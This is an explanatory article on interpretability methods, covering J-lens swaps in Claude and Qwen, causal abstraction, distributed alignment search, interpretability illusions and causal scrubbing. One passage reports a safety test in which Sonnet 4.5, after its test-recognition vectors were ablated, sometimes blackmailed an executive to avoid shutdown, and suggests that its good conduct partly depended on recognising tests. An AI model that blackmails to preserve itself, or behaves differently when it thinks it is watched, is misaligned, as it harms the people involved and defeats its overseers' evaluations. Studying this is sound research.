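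The swaps failed mostly when the original concept was only weakly present in its J-lens vector before the swap. Number words had the weakest presence. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or may represent them in directions that don't match the vectors for the number tokens. Under the second explanation, the swap failed because it changed the wrong directions.

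The doubled swap is a cruder test. In the two-dimensional example, a normal swap turns amounts of 3 and 0.5 into 0.5 and 3, while doubling the change turns them into −2 and 5.5. This no longer exchanges the two amounts, and it may put the activation in a state that no ordinary prompt produces. The extra 25 successes still show that the direction has some influence, but they're weaker evidence that the model normally uses it this way.

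Some concepts have no J-lens vector because they take more than one token. For "photosynthesis", the J-lens can only show a fragment such as "phot". Gurnee and colleagues tried to fill this gap with a "template lens". They had Claude write short passages that lead up to a given word, averaged the activations just before the word was due, and built a vector from the average. When asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, the model answers "Russian", but replacing Tchaikovsky with Beethoven in its activations changes the answer to "German". The template lens works about equally well for short and long words. Like the tuned lens, it sometimes shows the final answer too early, so it is less reliable for identifying intermediate steps.

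### A passage that stays Spanish

In one experiment, researchers gave the model a Spanish passage without naming the language and asked it to do one of four tasks: name the language, answer a question that depends on it, continue the passage, or say whether the passage switches language partway through. They replaced the model's internal representation of "Spanish" with that of "French" across the tokens of the question.

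| Task | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Give the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Spot an inserted French sentence | Yes | Yes |

Across eight passages, Claude's answers followed the swap in nearly every trial of the first two kinds of task, but the swap hardly changed how it continued the text or spotted the intruder. The J-lens showed "Spanish" about equally often in all of these tasks, so a researcher who only read the activations would have had no reason to expect a difference.

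The word "Spanish" can therefore be present in the J-space during two tasks and have a large effect on one but almost none on the other. This adds to the result from the arithmetic model, where probes could read a quotient at a token but the output didn't take it from there.

When the model continues in Spanish, it could be getting the language from the passage. The swap covered only the question, so attention could still bring forward whatever information the passage's words carried. The experiment doesn't trace this route, but it does show that the model names the language by a different one, because it answered "French" even though the passage was equally available.

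A second experiment used line lengths. Given text broken into lines of similar width, the model continues it and breaks its own lines at about the right column, so it keeps some sort of count. No numbers appeared in the J-lens while the model did this, and swapping all the forties for sixties did not move the line breaks. When the researchers asked how many characters a line had, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked for the first letter of the number, the swap changed the answer from "F" to "S". So the model can keep a quantity in a form that the J-lens doesn't detect and bring it into the J-space when it needs the quantity to answer a question.

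A vector's role can also depend on the layer. In one test, a sentence mentions croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, and the model has to name either the country described or a country that is *not* described. Removing the "France" vector from the later middle layers made the model less likely to say "France" in both cases. When the vector was removed from the earlier middle layers, the model could still name France, but it said "France" about five times as often when it was supposed to name another country. Apparently the model uses the vector in these earlier layers to avoid saying "France".

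Gurnee and colleagues describe the pattern as a difference between flexible and automatic processing. They tested this more broadly by removing the ten strongest J-lens vectors at each position across a band of layers, except those for tokens the model was about to output. The heaviest version of this ablation brought accuracy on two-hop questions close to zero but barely affected multiple-choice questions or sentiment judgements. It hurt performance on school mathematics problems much more when the model had to answer immediately than when it could write out its working. They concede that they can't predict whether a new task will depend on the J-space, so for now "automatic" is mostly a label for tasks that the model could still do after the ablation.

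### Finding a variable without finding the algorithm

Nanda is persuaded that Claude has some shared store for intermediate results and that the J-lens gives access to part of it, but he is less sure about the finer claims. He also distinguishes interpretability techniques that find the variables a model stores from those that find the algorithm that computes and uses them. The J-lens finds variables, which limits what any of these experiments can establish.

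The swap shows that the answer to the spider question depends on "spider", but not how "spins webs" leads to "spider" or which attention heads and MLP layers lead from "spider" to "8". Two networks could both answer "6" after the swap even if one looks up a stored leg count for each animal and the other works out that a spider is an arachnid and that arachnids have eight legs.

Swaps can still rule out some algorithms, as they did for the network that adds three numbers. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 the calculation (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. The J-lens shows 21, then 42, then the answer, 49, along with the word "doubled". The researchers swapped these one at a time.

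| Swap | Answer that the steps imply | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 21 for 63 | 63 × 2 + 7 = 133 | 133 becomes the top answer |
| 42 for 63 | 63 + 7 = 70 | 70 becomes the top answer |
| "doubled" for "tripled" | 21 × 3 + 7 = 70 | 70 becomes the top answer |
| The 7 for another number | Depends on the number | The implied answer gains, but 49 stays on top |
| The 4 or the 17 for another number | Depends on the number | Almost no change |

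The first two rows are the best evidence. The researchers put in 63 both times. When 63 replaced 21, the model doubled it and added 7 to get 133. When 63 replaced 42, the model only added 7 and got 70. The two results should have been alike if the swap merely pushed the model towards saying a number.

In the last row, 21 appears in the J-space already computed, and changing the 4 or the 17 there has no effect, so the model seems to do its first addition somewhere else. When the researchers traced how J-lens vectors influence one another from layer to layer, they found that most of the influence on the answer ran through the remainder, which has no labels. They know that the model has 21 and what it does with that number, but not how it adds 4 and 17.

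A separate check on Opus 4.5 didn't use the J-lens. For each intermediate number, the researchers averaged activations over many prompts where it had its true value and over many where it had some other value, then added the difference between the averages to the stream at one layer at a time. Changing the 21 altered the answer only around 71% of the way through the network, changing the 42 only around 79%, and changing the 49 only in the last few layers. The J-lens shows each number at the same depth. Nanda gives this result extra weight because an error peculiar to the J-lens couldn't have produced it.

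He trusts interventions less when the model then writes a long text. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, Sonnet 4.5 plays an email assistant that learns of an executive's affair and of his plan to shut it down. The model usually remarks that the situation looks like a test, and in 180 runs it never attempted blackmail. After Gurnee and colleagues removed the J-lens vectors for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation", remarks about a test fell from 71% of runs to 3%, and the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. They conclude that recognising the test had been one cause of the good behaviour.

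But the edit also makes the model less likely to write those words. If its reasoning leaves them out, everything it writes afterwards may change, whether or not the edit removed any inner recognition. Nanda expects that there is a real effect, but calls the result confounded. One could try to separate the two explanations by blocking the words in the output without editing the middle layers.

### The same tests on other models

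Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia built a J-lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from Alibaba. They needed to average over only 25 short passages, and Gurnee and colleagues had found that ten work nearly as well as a thousand.

Nanda reports that the core claims replicated, but the results for individual experiments were mixed. Swaps had a weak effect on what the model said it was thinking of. Reading and swapping both worked well in tests with intermediate concepts in another language. The rhyme and arithmetic experiments failed. Nanda suspects that his team made a mistake or that the model is too weak for the tasks. Either could be right, since the team had to write new test questions and didn't refine them much.

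On two-hop questions, swapping the intermediate concept changed Qwen's answers, but the team found that swapping the answers directly always worked better. We would expect this if the intermediate swap worked by carrying some of the answer with it. Nanda thinks the questions Qwen could manage were too easy and relied on pairs like France and Paris, whose vectors are closely related. The difference in depth is evidence that Claude's results don't come from the swap carrying the answer, but that explanation remains plausible for Qwen.

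His team also found something that may be closer to an algorithm. Qwen's vocabulary contains Chinese tokens that stand for whole phrases, and on puns, lines of verse and other ambiguous text, the J-lens showed tokens meaning "what does this mean". Pushing the activations away from these tokens made the model miss more puns and requests for wordplay. Nanda suggests the tokens might mark a procedure the model is about to run, whereas J-lens vectors normally mark a value it has stored. The result is preliminary, because simply removing the tokens had little effect, and strong pushes can impair a model in ways unrelated to the tokens' meaning.

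Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, tried the method on two looped transformers, which send the stream through the same layers several times. In Ouro-2.6B the whole stack of 48 layers runs four times, and in Huginn-0125 a core of four layers runs sixteen times. Both models had concepts that a J-lens could read and that interventions could change, but the standard recipe failed on both.

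In Ouro, a J-lens aimed at the final output showed only punctuation for the first three passes, but lenses aimed at the end of each pass showed the concepts from the second pass on. Wang and Reid followed "Italy" through a riddle about the currency of the country shaped like a boot. The concept was present in the second and third passes, but the averaged Jacobian couldn't carry it from one to the other. They think this happens because training requires Ouro to have a readable answer at the end of every pass, so it turns its concepts into tokens there and rebuilds them in the next pass. An edit in one pass therefore doesn't last, and it has to continue through all the remaining passes to have an effect.

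Redirecting a concept that the model has worked out itself and injecting a new one both change what Claude says, but only redirecting worked in Huginn. When Wang and Reid redirected a concept, Huginn's words followed 98% of the time. When they injected a new concept and asked Huginn to report it, it never did so in 97 attempts. In Sonnet 4.5, injecting a J-lens vector led the model to name the concept in most trials. A test that relied on injection alone would have suggested that Huginn has no store of concepts like Claude's.

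An ablation can miss a concept in the same way. In one experiment, removing a single J-lens direction had no effect. From that result alone, Wang and Reid could have concluded that the model didn't use the concept, but when they removed ten directions at once, there was an effect.

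## Testing a whole algorithm by swapping its variables

Finding a value such as 21 inside Claude doesn't show what algorithm produced it. To test an algorithm, a researcher has to write it down in full, specify where the network stores the result of each step, and swap those results, as with the partial sums in the three-number network.

If the network's answers always change as the algorithm's do, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. Let τ be a translation from the network's internal values to the algorithm's variables. For every input x and every intervention i, the following has to hold:

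τ(network's state on x after i) = algorithm's state on τ(x) after τ(i)

Intervening on the network and then translating its state into the algorithm's variables must give the same result as translating first and then intervening on the algorithm. In practice, researchers mostly compare final answers and use interchange interventions, which set a variable to the value it takes in a run on another input.

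### Sixteen pairs worked by hand

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give an example small enough to check completely. A network takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and should answer yes only if both are 1. It has two neurons:

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The network outputs yes if h₁ + h₂ is more than 1.8. The sum is 1.88 for the input (1, 1) and at most 1.28 for the others, so the output is always correct.

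The proposed algorithm stores the first input in one variable and the second in another, then answers yes if both are 1. If h₁ holds the first variable, swapping h₁ should make the network give the algorithm's answer for the source's x₁ and the base's x₂. Each cell below gives the algorithm's answer and then the network's.

| Base input | Source (0, 0) | Source (0, 1) | Source (1, 0) | Source (1, 1) |
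|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | no, no | no, no | no, no | no, no |
| (0, 1) | no, no | no, no | yes, yes | yes, **no** |
| (1, 0) | no, no | no, no | no, no | no, no |
| (1, 1) | no, no | no, no | yes, yes | yes, yes |

The two agree on 15 of the 16 pairs, which gives an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of about 94%.

That score is less impressive than it sounds, because in 12 of the 16 pairs the swap leaves the algorithm's answer the same as it was on the base input. A neuron with no effect on the output would therefore score 75%. The swap should change the answer in the other four pairs, and the network gets three of those right. An IIA score means little unless we know what an irrelevant part of the network would score on the same pairs.

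The failure comes from base (0, 1) and source (1, 1). The source's h₁ is 0.60 and the base's h₂ is 0.94, and their sum of 1.54 is too small for a yes. The second input subtracts 0.34 from h₁, so h₁ isn't a clean copy of the first input.

The algorithm could still be right and the guess about where its variables are could be wrong. The network's weights rotate the input by 20 degrees, so rotating the activation back by 20 degrees recovers the inputs:

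z₁ = 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂ = x₁

z₂ = −0.34h₁ + 0.94h₂ = x₂

If the researcher swaps z₁ instead of h₁ and then rotates the result back into neuron activations, the network agrees with the algorithm on all 16 pairs. Each variable is spread over both neurons, so no test of single neurons would have found it.

### Learning the rotation

In a real network nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Geiger and colleagues' method, distributed alignment search (DAS), learns one:

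1. Choose a layer and token position, and decide how many coordinates, k, to assign to the variable.
2. Start with a random rotation R, which turns an activation h into new coordinates z = Rh.
3. Run the network on a base and a source input, and rotate both activations.
4. Replace the first k coordinates of the base's z with the source's, rotate back, and let the network finish its run.
5. Swap the same variable in the algorithm and note its answer.
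6. Adjust R slightly so that the network's answer moves towards the algorithm's.
7. Repeat over many pairs, then compute the IIA.

The network's weights stay fixed throughout. Stanford AI Lab describes the opposite procedure, interchange intervention training, in which the researcher chooses the location in advance and trains the weights until the network follows the algorithm there.

DAS chooses the rotation that makes the swaps succeed, so a high score partly measures how good the search was. It therefore needs more controls than the method of Gurnee and colleagues, who had their J-lens vectors before they tried any swaps.

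Geiger and colleagues first tried DAS on a small network that compares two pairs of objects and answers yes if both pairs match or neither does. The natural algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the results. DAS reached an IIA of 100% for this algorithm in the first layer, while a search through groups of neurons reached only 60%. The 100% is less impressive because it was measured on the same pairs that were used to train the rotation.

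They then checked whether the coordinates for "the left pair matches" actually stored the objects. They applied a second rotation within those coordinates to look for the identity of the first object. It scored 51%, about chance, so the network seems to store the relation without the objects.

The same check gave the opposite result on BERT, an older language model. The team had trained it to judge whether one sentence follows from another when they differ in one word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS found coordinates for whether the first word implies the second, again with an IIA of 100%. But the second rotation could separate out the identity of a single word with an IIA of up to 98%. The coordinates held the two words, and swapping both words also swaps their relation, so the team could not have learned this from the perfect score alone.

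### How Alpaca checks a price

In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) applied the method to a general-purpose language model, which they believed nobody had done before. They used Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions, which is tiny by current standards. They prompted it to say yes only if a price lay in a given range, and it answered correctly 85% of the time.

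They compared four algorithms, all of which solve the task perfectly:

- Check whether the price is above the lower bound, and leave everything else to the final step.
- Check the price against the lower bound and the upper bound separately, then combine the two results.
- Find the mid-point of the range, and check whether the price is within half the range's width of it.
- Store the range as a single item, and compare the price with it at the end.

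Swaps can distinguish these. Suppose the base prompt asks whether 3.50 is between 2.00 and 5.00, so the answer is yes. The table shows what the answer should become when the swapped variable comes from each of three source prompts.

| Variable swapped | 6.00 in 5.00–8.00 | 1.00 in 2.00–9.00 | 9.50 in 2.00–9.00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the lower bound? | yes | no | yes |
| Below the upper bound? | yes | yes | no |
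| Mid-point of the range | no | no | no |
| The range itself | no | yes | yes |

Wu and colleagues used Boundless DAS, a version of DAS that also learns how many coordinates a variable needs. They applied it in seven of the model's 32 layers, at each token from the price onwards, and reported the best of three training runs.

| Algorithm | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound only | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
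| Both bounds | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| Mid-point | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| Whole range | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

The two algorithms that check bounds score best. They are compatible, since checking only the lower bound is an incomplete description of checking both. Wu and colleagues conclude that Alpaca uses two yes-or-no variables, but add that other abstractions may also be correct.

The case against the other two is weaker. The mid-point and the range depend only on the instruction, which Alpaca processes before the price. The search covered the price and the tokens after it, plus one earlier token as a control. Alpaca could store the range at the instruction tokens and retrieve it from there, and this search would have missed it. It has to store the bounds somewhere to compare the price with them. So the low scores show only that the search found no swappable versions of these variables at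 the later tokens, not that Alpaca never computes them.

The transfer tests are more convincing than the main scores. A rotation trained on the range 5.49–8.49 scored 0.94 there and 0.95 on the range 2.51–5.51. Rotations trained on the original prompts still scored 0.83 both when the team added irrelevant text at the start and when the model had to answer "True" or "False" instead of "Yes" or "No". A rotation that only pushed the model towards the word "Yes" should have failed when the answer words changed.

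The team also ran the search on an untrained network with the same design. Some alignments in its first layer scored as high as 69%, about the same as always giving the most common answer (66%). The search could just as well make this network output "dog" and "give". All these alignments fell to 0% in the transfer tests.

### A patch that works through a dormant route

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) calls a swap an interpretability illusion when it produces the right answer through a part of the network that is normally inactive.

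A simple example is a network that should output its input x. It computes three internal values: r and c, which both equal x, and d, which is 0 on every input. Its output is r + 2d. The network never uses c, and d adds nothing on any input, so the output comes entirely from r.

Suppose a researcher studies only the plane formed by c and d. For the base input 1, (c, d) is (1, 0), and for the source input 5, it is (5, 0). Swapping c has no effect because nothing reads it. Swapping d only replaces 0 with 0, so swapping both has no effect either.

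But the researcher can also swap along the diagonal direction (1, 1). Matching the source along the diagonal moves the base by (2, 2), from (1, 0) to (3, 2). The output becomes 1 + 2 × 2 = 5, the same as the source would give. So the diagonal seems to store x, and the network seems to read x from it.

The diagonal combines a value that changes with the input but has no influence with a constant value that does have influence. DAS could easily settle on such a direction, since it is trained to find whatever makes the swap succeed. Makelov, Lange and Nanda found such illusions in a language model completing names and recalling facts. They don't reject the method altogether, since they also showed a faithful one-dimensional patch in a model that earlier work had already mapped.

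One way to expose the illusion is to split the direction into a part that can affect later layers and a part that can't, then swap only the first part. For the diagonal, the first part is d, and the effect disappears when only d is swapped.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that intuitive, desirable explanations can also count as illusions by this standard. For example, suppose an activation holds two numbers, (a, b), and the rest of the network uses only their sum. The first coordinate stores a. With base (1, 4) and source (5, 2), swapping that coordinate changes the output from 5 to 9, which is correct for 5 + 4. The direction (1, 0) splits into (½, ½), which affects the sum, and (½, −½), which doesn't. Swapping only along the direction that affects the sum moves the activation to (2, 5) and gives 7, so the test rejects a correct explanation.

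The reply also argues that the illusions found in practice came from the way Makelov, Lange and Nanda trained and evaluated their patches. That may be so, but the c and d example doesn't depend on training choices, and the diagonal is a wrong account of that network. Swapping the whole plane distinguishes the two examples. The output stays the same when the route is dormant, and becomes the source's full answer of 7 when the plane really stores a and b. In a larger network, effects that cancel each other could make this check unreliable.

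### States the network never reaches

The diagonal patch sets d to 2, although d is 0 on every input. The general objection is that a network's response to a state that no input produces may be no evidence of how the network normally works.

The usual defence of interchange interventions is that the swapped-in value comes from a real run. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) cite this in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, as a reason to prefer them to adding noise or setting values to constants. It's a good reason, but a swap can still combine real values into an activation that no input produces. In the failed pair from the two-neuron network, 0.60 is an ordinary value for h₁ and 0.94 for h₂, but no input produces both together. After the rotation, every swap gives an activation that some input does produce, so this objection doesn't apply to the 100% score.

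Swapping variables can put the algorithm in an impossible state. In the price task, a researcher could take a base prompt where the price is above the upper bound and import "not above the lower bound" from a source prompt. The variables would then describe a price that is both too high and too low. The algorithm would still answer no, but we can't predict what Alpaca will do with an activation that represents such a price.

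Unusual states don't always matter. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS as dividing an activation into one subspace for each variable and an extra one for activity that doesn't affect behaviour. An unusual value would be harmless if it were confined to the extra subspace, but not if it were in something like d, and an IIA score can't distinguish the two cases.

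### A map that fits any algorithm

The definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible map from activations to variables, not only linear ones such as rotations. This is a problem because, with a flexible enough map, one can find almost any algorithm in almost any network.

For example, another way to solve the two-neuron network's task is to check whether the two inputs are equal, then answer yes if they are equal and the first is 1. No part of the network compares its inputs, but it has only four ordinary activations, one for each pair of input values, so a map can label each activation with the values of "equal" and "first input".

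| Input | First input | Equal? |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | yes |
| (0, 1) | 0 | no |
| (1, 0) | 1 | no |
| (1, 1) | 1 | yes |

To swap "equal", the map looks up the new pair of labels and substitutes the activation that carries them. With base (1, 0) and source (0, 0), the new labels are 1 and yes, so the map substitutes the activation for (1, 1), and the network outputs yes, as the algorithm does. The outputs match for all 16 pairs of base and source, even though the map does all the comparing.

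No rotation can do the same. The swap has to turn a no into a yes with base (1, 0) and source (0, 0), and a yes into a no with base (1, 1) and source (0, 1). The source minus the base is (−1, 0) in both cases, so a linear swap adds the same change to the activation. That change can't raise h₁ + h₂ in one case and lower it in the other.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a general version. They show that any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network, with swapped-in values coming from runs on real inputs, if five assumptions hold:

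- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to place the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The result depends mainly on the two assumptions about activations. If every input has its own activation, the activation identifies the input, so a map can convert it into the value of any variable. If every output is reachable, the map can then select an activation that produces the answer the algorithm requires. Real networks may violate either assumption, though Sutter and colleagues argue that both roughly hold for language models.

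The proof shows only that such a map exists, so the team also tried to learn one by replacing the rotation in DAS with a reversible neural network. On the task with two pairs of objects, it reached more than 80% IIA on a network with random weights. With linear maps, the variables had looked much harder to find in the last layer of the trained network than in the first. That difference disappeared with the more flexible map, so it no longer provided evidence about where the network computes the variables.

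The next experiments used Pythia, a family of small language models, on a task where the model has to complete a sentence with the right one of two names. The algorithm checks the order in which the names appear. Of the four models tested, only the two larger ones, with 160 and 410 million parameters, learned the task. Flexible maps aligned the algorithm even with the two smaller ones, and reached 100% IIA on every model before any training. An untrained model can't do the task, so the skill must have come from the map. These results go further than the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task.

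In the 410-million-parameter model, the most flexible map scored nearly 100% at every stage of training. The linear map's score rose roughly in step with the model's own accuracy, which began to improve after about 3,000 training steps. Sutter and colleagues share the intuition that this seems to strongly favor linear maps, but say they can't justify it formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy. There's good evidence that networks store some information non-linearly, and a linear map would miss it.

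Their dilemma is that a high score means nothing without a restriction on the map, and any restriction is an assumption about how networks store information. They recommend linear maps where there is reason to think the variable is stored linearly, and otherwise some trade-off between the map's accuracy and its complexity. Researchers never settled the same problem with probes, where a powerful enough probe can learn the task by itself.

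New kinds of input may be a better safeguard, since fresh examples of the same kind are too easy a test. The flexible maps worked on fresh sentences with familiar names but failed on names that hadn't appeared in training. The chance alignments in the untrained version of Alpaca failed in a similar way. If the inputs change enough, a map that has memorised the answers should fail, while one that has found a real variable may still work.

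### Comparing methods on the same variables

The scores so far come from researchers who chose their own models, pairs and baselines. MIB fixes these so that methods can be compared. In one of its two tracks, participants locate a given variable in a given model, and MIB scores their submissions on a private test set. For most tasks the score is IIA, computed only on inputs that the model answers correctly.

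Each task comes with source inputs chosen so that swapping different variables should produce different answers. In a multiple-choice question with options A to D, the model might first find the position of the right answer and then look up its letter. Suppose the right answer to the base question is D, and the source question has options P to S, of which the second is right. If the researcher replaces the base question's position with the source's, the model should answer B, but if she replaces the letter, it should answer Q.

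For two-digit addition, the variable is the carry. The base 17 + 25 has a carry and the source 30 + 47 doesn't, so a successful swap changes the answer from 42 to 32. Half of the test pairs are random, and in many of those the carry stays the same. In the other half, a successful swap always changes the answer, which avoids uninformative pairs like the 12 in the two-neuron example.

The table compares DAS with a baseline that swaps the whole activation. It gives the average IIA over all layers, with the best layer in brackets.

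| Variable | Model | DAS | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter of the answer | Gemma-2 2B | 95% (100%) | 62% (100%) |
| Position of the answer | Gemma-2 2B | 79% (96%) | 43% (69%) |
| Carry | Llama-3.1 8B | 52% (66%) | 35% (46%) |
| Carry | Gemma-2 2B | 31% (37%) | 30% (36%) |

At the best layer, swapping everything changes the letter every time, as expected close to the output. Position is a harder test because the researcher has to change it without changing the letter, and DAS does this well. Mueller and colleagues consider the carry results to be at chance for Gemma and only weakly positive for Llama.

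These models may still compute a carry despite a poor score for it, since the baselines covered only two token positions and were based on the assumption that the carry would be a separate, swappable quantity there.

DAS did best overall, but it was also the only method tested that uses the algorithm to build its directions. Sparse autoencoders learn a large dictionary of directions from activations alone. Even when the researchers used the algorithm to pick the best of these directions, the results were no better than those from picking individual neurons.

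A good score on MIB shows only that the algorithm and the network agree. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) call such agreement necessary but not sufficient, and try to determine whether two networks work the same way without naming an algorithm. They make variants of each network by changing parts that don't affect its behaviour, then check whether one network's activations resemble those of its own variants more than they resemble the other network's. If they don't, the two networks count as equivalent and score near 1.

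They tested this on networks hand-built to run one of six known procedures for deciding whether a list contains each of the numbers 1 to 10 exactly once. Networks that run the same procedure scored high against each other. Networks that run different procedures but all sort the list first averaged 0.43 against one another, and only 0.01 against networks that count. The method could reveal that two networks differ even when one algorithm aligns with both, but it can't show what either network is doing.

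### How much a score can vary

An IIA score is an estimate from a sample of pairs, but papers often report it without a margin of error. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) treats it as a survey result, so the researcher first has to specify which inputs and interventions the score covers. The choice matters because the same swap in the two-neuron network scores 94% over all 16 pairs and 75% over the four where the answer should change. With an algorithm that has many variables, swapping each with probability 0.1 is a much milder test than swapping each with probability 0.5.

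Once the population is fixed, standard statistics apply. If the researcher draws n pairs independently and decides on n beforehand, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true score lies within this distance of the measured one:

√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

With 1,000 pairs, the margin at 95% confidence is about 0.043. The difference between 0.90 and 0.86 in the Alpaca experiment would be about as large as the margin on either score. Narrowing the margin to 0.01 takes more than 18,000 pairs.

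The formula fails if the researcher keeps checking the result and stops when it looks good. Asiaee replaces it with a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that all contain the true value with the stated probability, however often the researcher checks. In the simplest version, the n-th check uses 6δ/(π²n²) in place of δ, and these values add up to δ over all n. This increases the margin after 1,000 pairs to about 0.095. A more refined version takes into account that scores near 0 or 1 vary little, and reduces the number of pairs needed by a factor of 10 to 30 in his experiments.

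Researchers also look for failures by trying more swaps of the kind that have already failed, which makes a plain average understate the score. Asiaee's method keeps some of the sampling random and gives the over-sampled swaps less weight, so that the average still describes the original population of swaps. When he applied the method to small image classifiers and to GPT-2 Small, he could certify some high scores, but he also found that some apparent differences between methods had no statistical support.

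These guarantees cover only sampling error. An untrained Pythia model aligned through a flexible map would also get an equally narrow interval around 100%.

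## Replacing the activity of attention heads: bracket checking and name completion

Attention heads are already separate parts of the network, so a researcher can test a claim about them without learning a rotation. This also rules out the possibility that a flexible map is performing the computation credited to the network. The researcher must still specify what each relevant head carries and claim that nothing else in the network matters.

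*Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety group Redwood Research, describes a way to test such a claim as a whole. The researcher first draws the hypothesis as a graph. Each node is a step of the proposed algorithm, linked to the part of the network that supposedly carries it out. Causal scrubbing then replaces that part's activity with its activity on a different input for which the step should have the same value, and checks that the model does as well as before. The interchange interventions in the last section mostly brought in a different value and checked that the answer changed to match.

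The graph determines which replacements to make. If a part of the network appears in the graph, its activation can come from any input on which the corresponding step of the algorithm has the same value. If a part doesn't appear, its activation can come from any input. The procedure works backwards from the output and makes all these replacements in the same run.

The score is based on the model's loss. On one example, the loss is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the right answer. The loss is near zero when the model is confident in the right answer and large when it is confident in a wrong one.

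loss recovered = (L_random − L_scrubbed) / (L_random − L_model)

L_model is the normal average loss and L_scrubbed is the loss after the replacements. To compute L_random, the researcher scores each of the model's answers against the label of another example.

### A transformer that checks brackets

Redwood Research tried this on a small transformer that classifies strings of up to 40 brackets as balanced or unbalanced. The model has three layers with two attention heads each and classifies 99.99% of random strings correctly.

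In the proposed algorithm, the model reads the string from right to left and tracks a depth, adding 1 for each closing bracket and subtracting 1 for each opening one. The string is balanced if the depth ends at 0 and never goes below 0.

| String | Depth, from right to left | Ends at 0? | Never below 0? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | 1, 2, 1, 0 | yes | yes |
| `()))` | 1, 2, 3, 2 | no | yes |
| `())(` | −1, 0, 1, 0 | yes | no |
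| `((()` | 1, 0, −1, −2 | no | no |

The researchers thought that a head in the first layer computes, for each position, the share of brackets from there onwards that are opening brackets. A share above one half means the depth is below 0. MLP layers turn these shares into the results of the two checks. Two later heads, called the count heads, carry the first result to the position where the model gives its answer, and a third, called the depth head, carries the second result there.

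Suppose the model has to classify the string `(())`, and depth is counted from right to left. The outputs of the count heads can come from a string like `())(`, where the depth also ends at 0, and the output of the depth head can come from `()))`, where the depth never goes below 0. Everything else can come from a random string. The model should still answer "balanced", although neither of the first two strings is balanced.

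The model's normal loss was 0.0003, L_random was 4.30 and the scrubbed loss was 0.52. The fraction of the loss recovered was therefore (4.30 − 0.52) / (4.30 − 0.0003), or 88%.

The count heads also treat a string that starts with a closing bracket as unbalanced, even if its depth ends at 0, as in `)(`. Adding this to the hypothesis raised the score to 93%. Most of the gain came from balanced strings, because the procedure no longer gave them activations from strings like `)(`.

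More detailed claims scored lower. One was that the count heads depend only on the first bracket and on the first-layer head's output at that position. Testing this claim recovered 88%, but taking that output from a random string still recovered 84%, so only four percentage points depended on the claim about what the first-layer head supplies.

To test another claim, about the depth head, the researchers replaced its input at each position with the input from a different string that matched on whether the share of opening brackets there was above one half. This recovered 77%. The depth head responds to a sign of imbalance at any position, and with up to 40 positions filled from different strings, at least one usually triggered a false detection. The first-layer head also attends slightly to earlier brackets, and correcting for that raised the score to 84%. The hypothesis that combined the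 detailed claims about both checks recovered 72%.

These percentages are less impressive than they look. About 26% of the strings are balanced. Giving every string a 26% chance of being balanced, without looking at it, would produce a loss of about 0.57, which the same formula would count as 87% recovered. L_random is so high because the model is very confident, and confident answers produce a large loss when they are scored against the wrong labels. Accuracy is easier to interpret. The model still classified 91% of strings correctly under the best high-level hypothesis and 82% under the most detailed one, whereas always answering "unbalanced" would get about 74%. A few months after publication, one of the authors admitted not really knowing what the recovered percentages meant.

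### How a false hypothesis can pass

The researchers could not tell from their first score, 88%, that they had missed the check on the first bracket. When two features nearly always agree on the data, scrubbing barely distinguishes a head that detects one from a head that detects the other, and it can't distinguish them at all if the features always agree.

Scrubbing can also improve a network's score by making errors cancel. Suppose two parts of a network add the same error to its output, either +1 or −1 depending on the input. The total error is then +2 or −2, so its square is always 4. If the hypothesis treats the two parts as unrelated, scrubbing fills them from different inputs. The errors then cancel half the time, and the average square falls to 2. The scrubbed network does better than the real one, which can hide the damage from leaving out a part that matters. Something similar happened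 with the bracket classifier. When the researchers treated the second attention layer's contribution at each position as irrelevant, the score for the depth head rose from 77% to 81%, and they didn't think the gain was justified.

A false hypothesis can even add information that the network lacks. Redwood Research imagines a model that is asked for the value of a bit (0 or 1) that it can't work out. In easy rounds, a right answer earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1. In hard rounds, a right answer earns 10 and a wrong one loses 20. "I don't know" scores 0. The best policy is to guess in easy rounds and say "I don't know" in hard ones, which averages 0.25 points per round if half the rounds are easy.

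Suppose someone claims that the model gives the right answer in hard rounds. Scrubbing can then replace a hard round with any round that has the same output under this hypothesis. Half of these rounds are easy ones in which the model happened to guess the bit that is correct in the hard round. The scrubbed model therefore averages 5 points in hard rounds and about 2.6 overall, even though it still can't work out the bit.

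Redwood Research suggests letting an adversary add details to a hypothesis to see whether the score changes. The group hasn't worked out how to do this when the adversary's graph has a different shape from the original.

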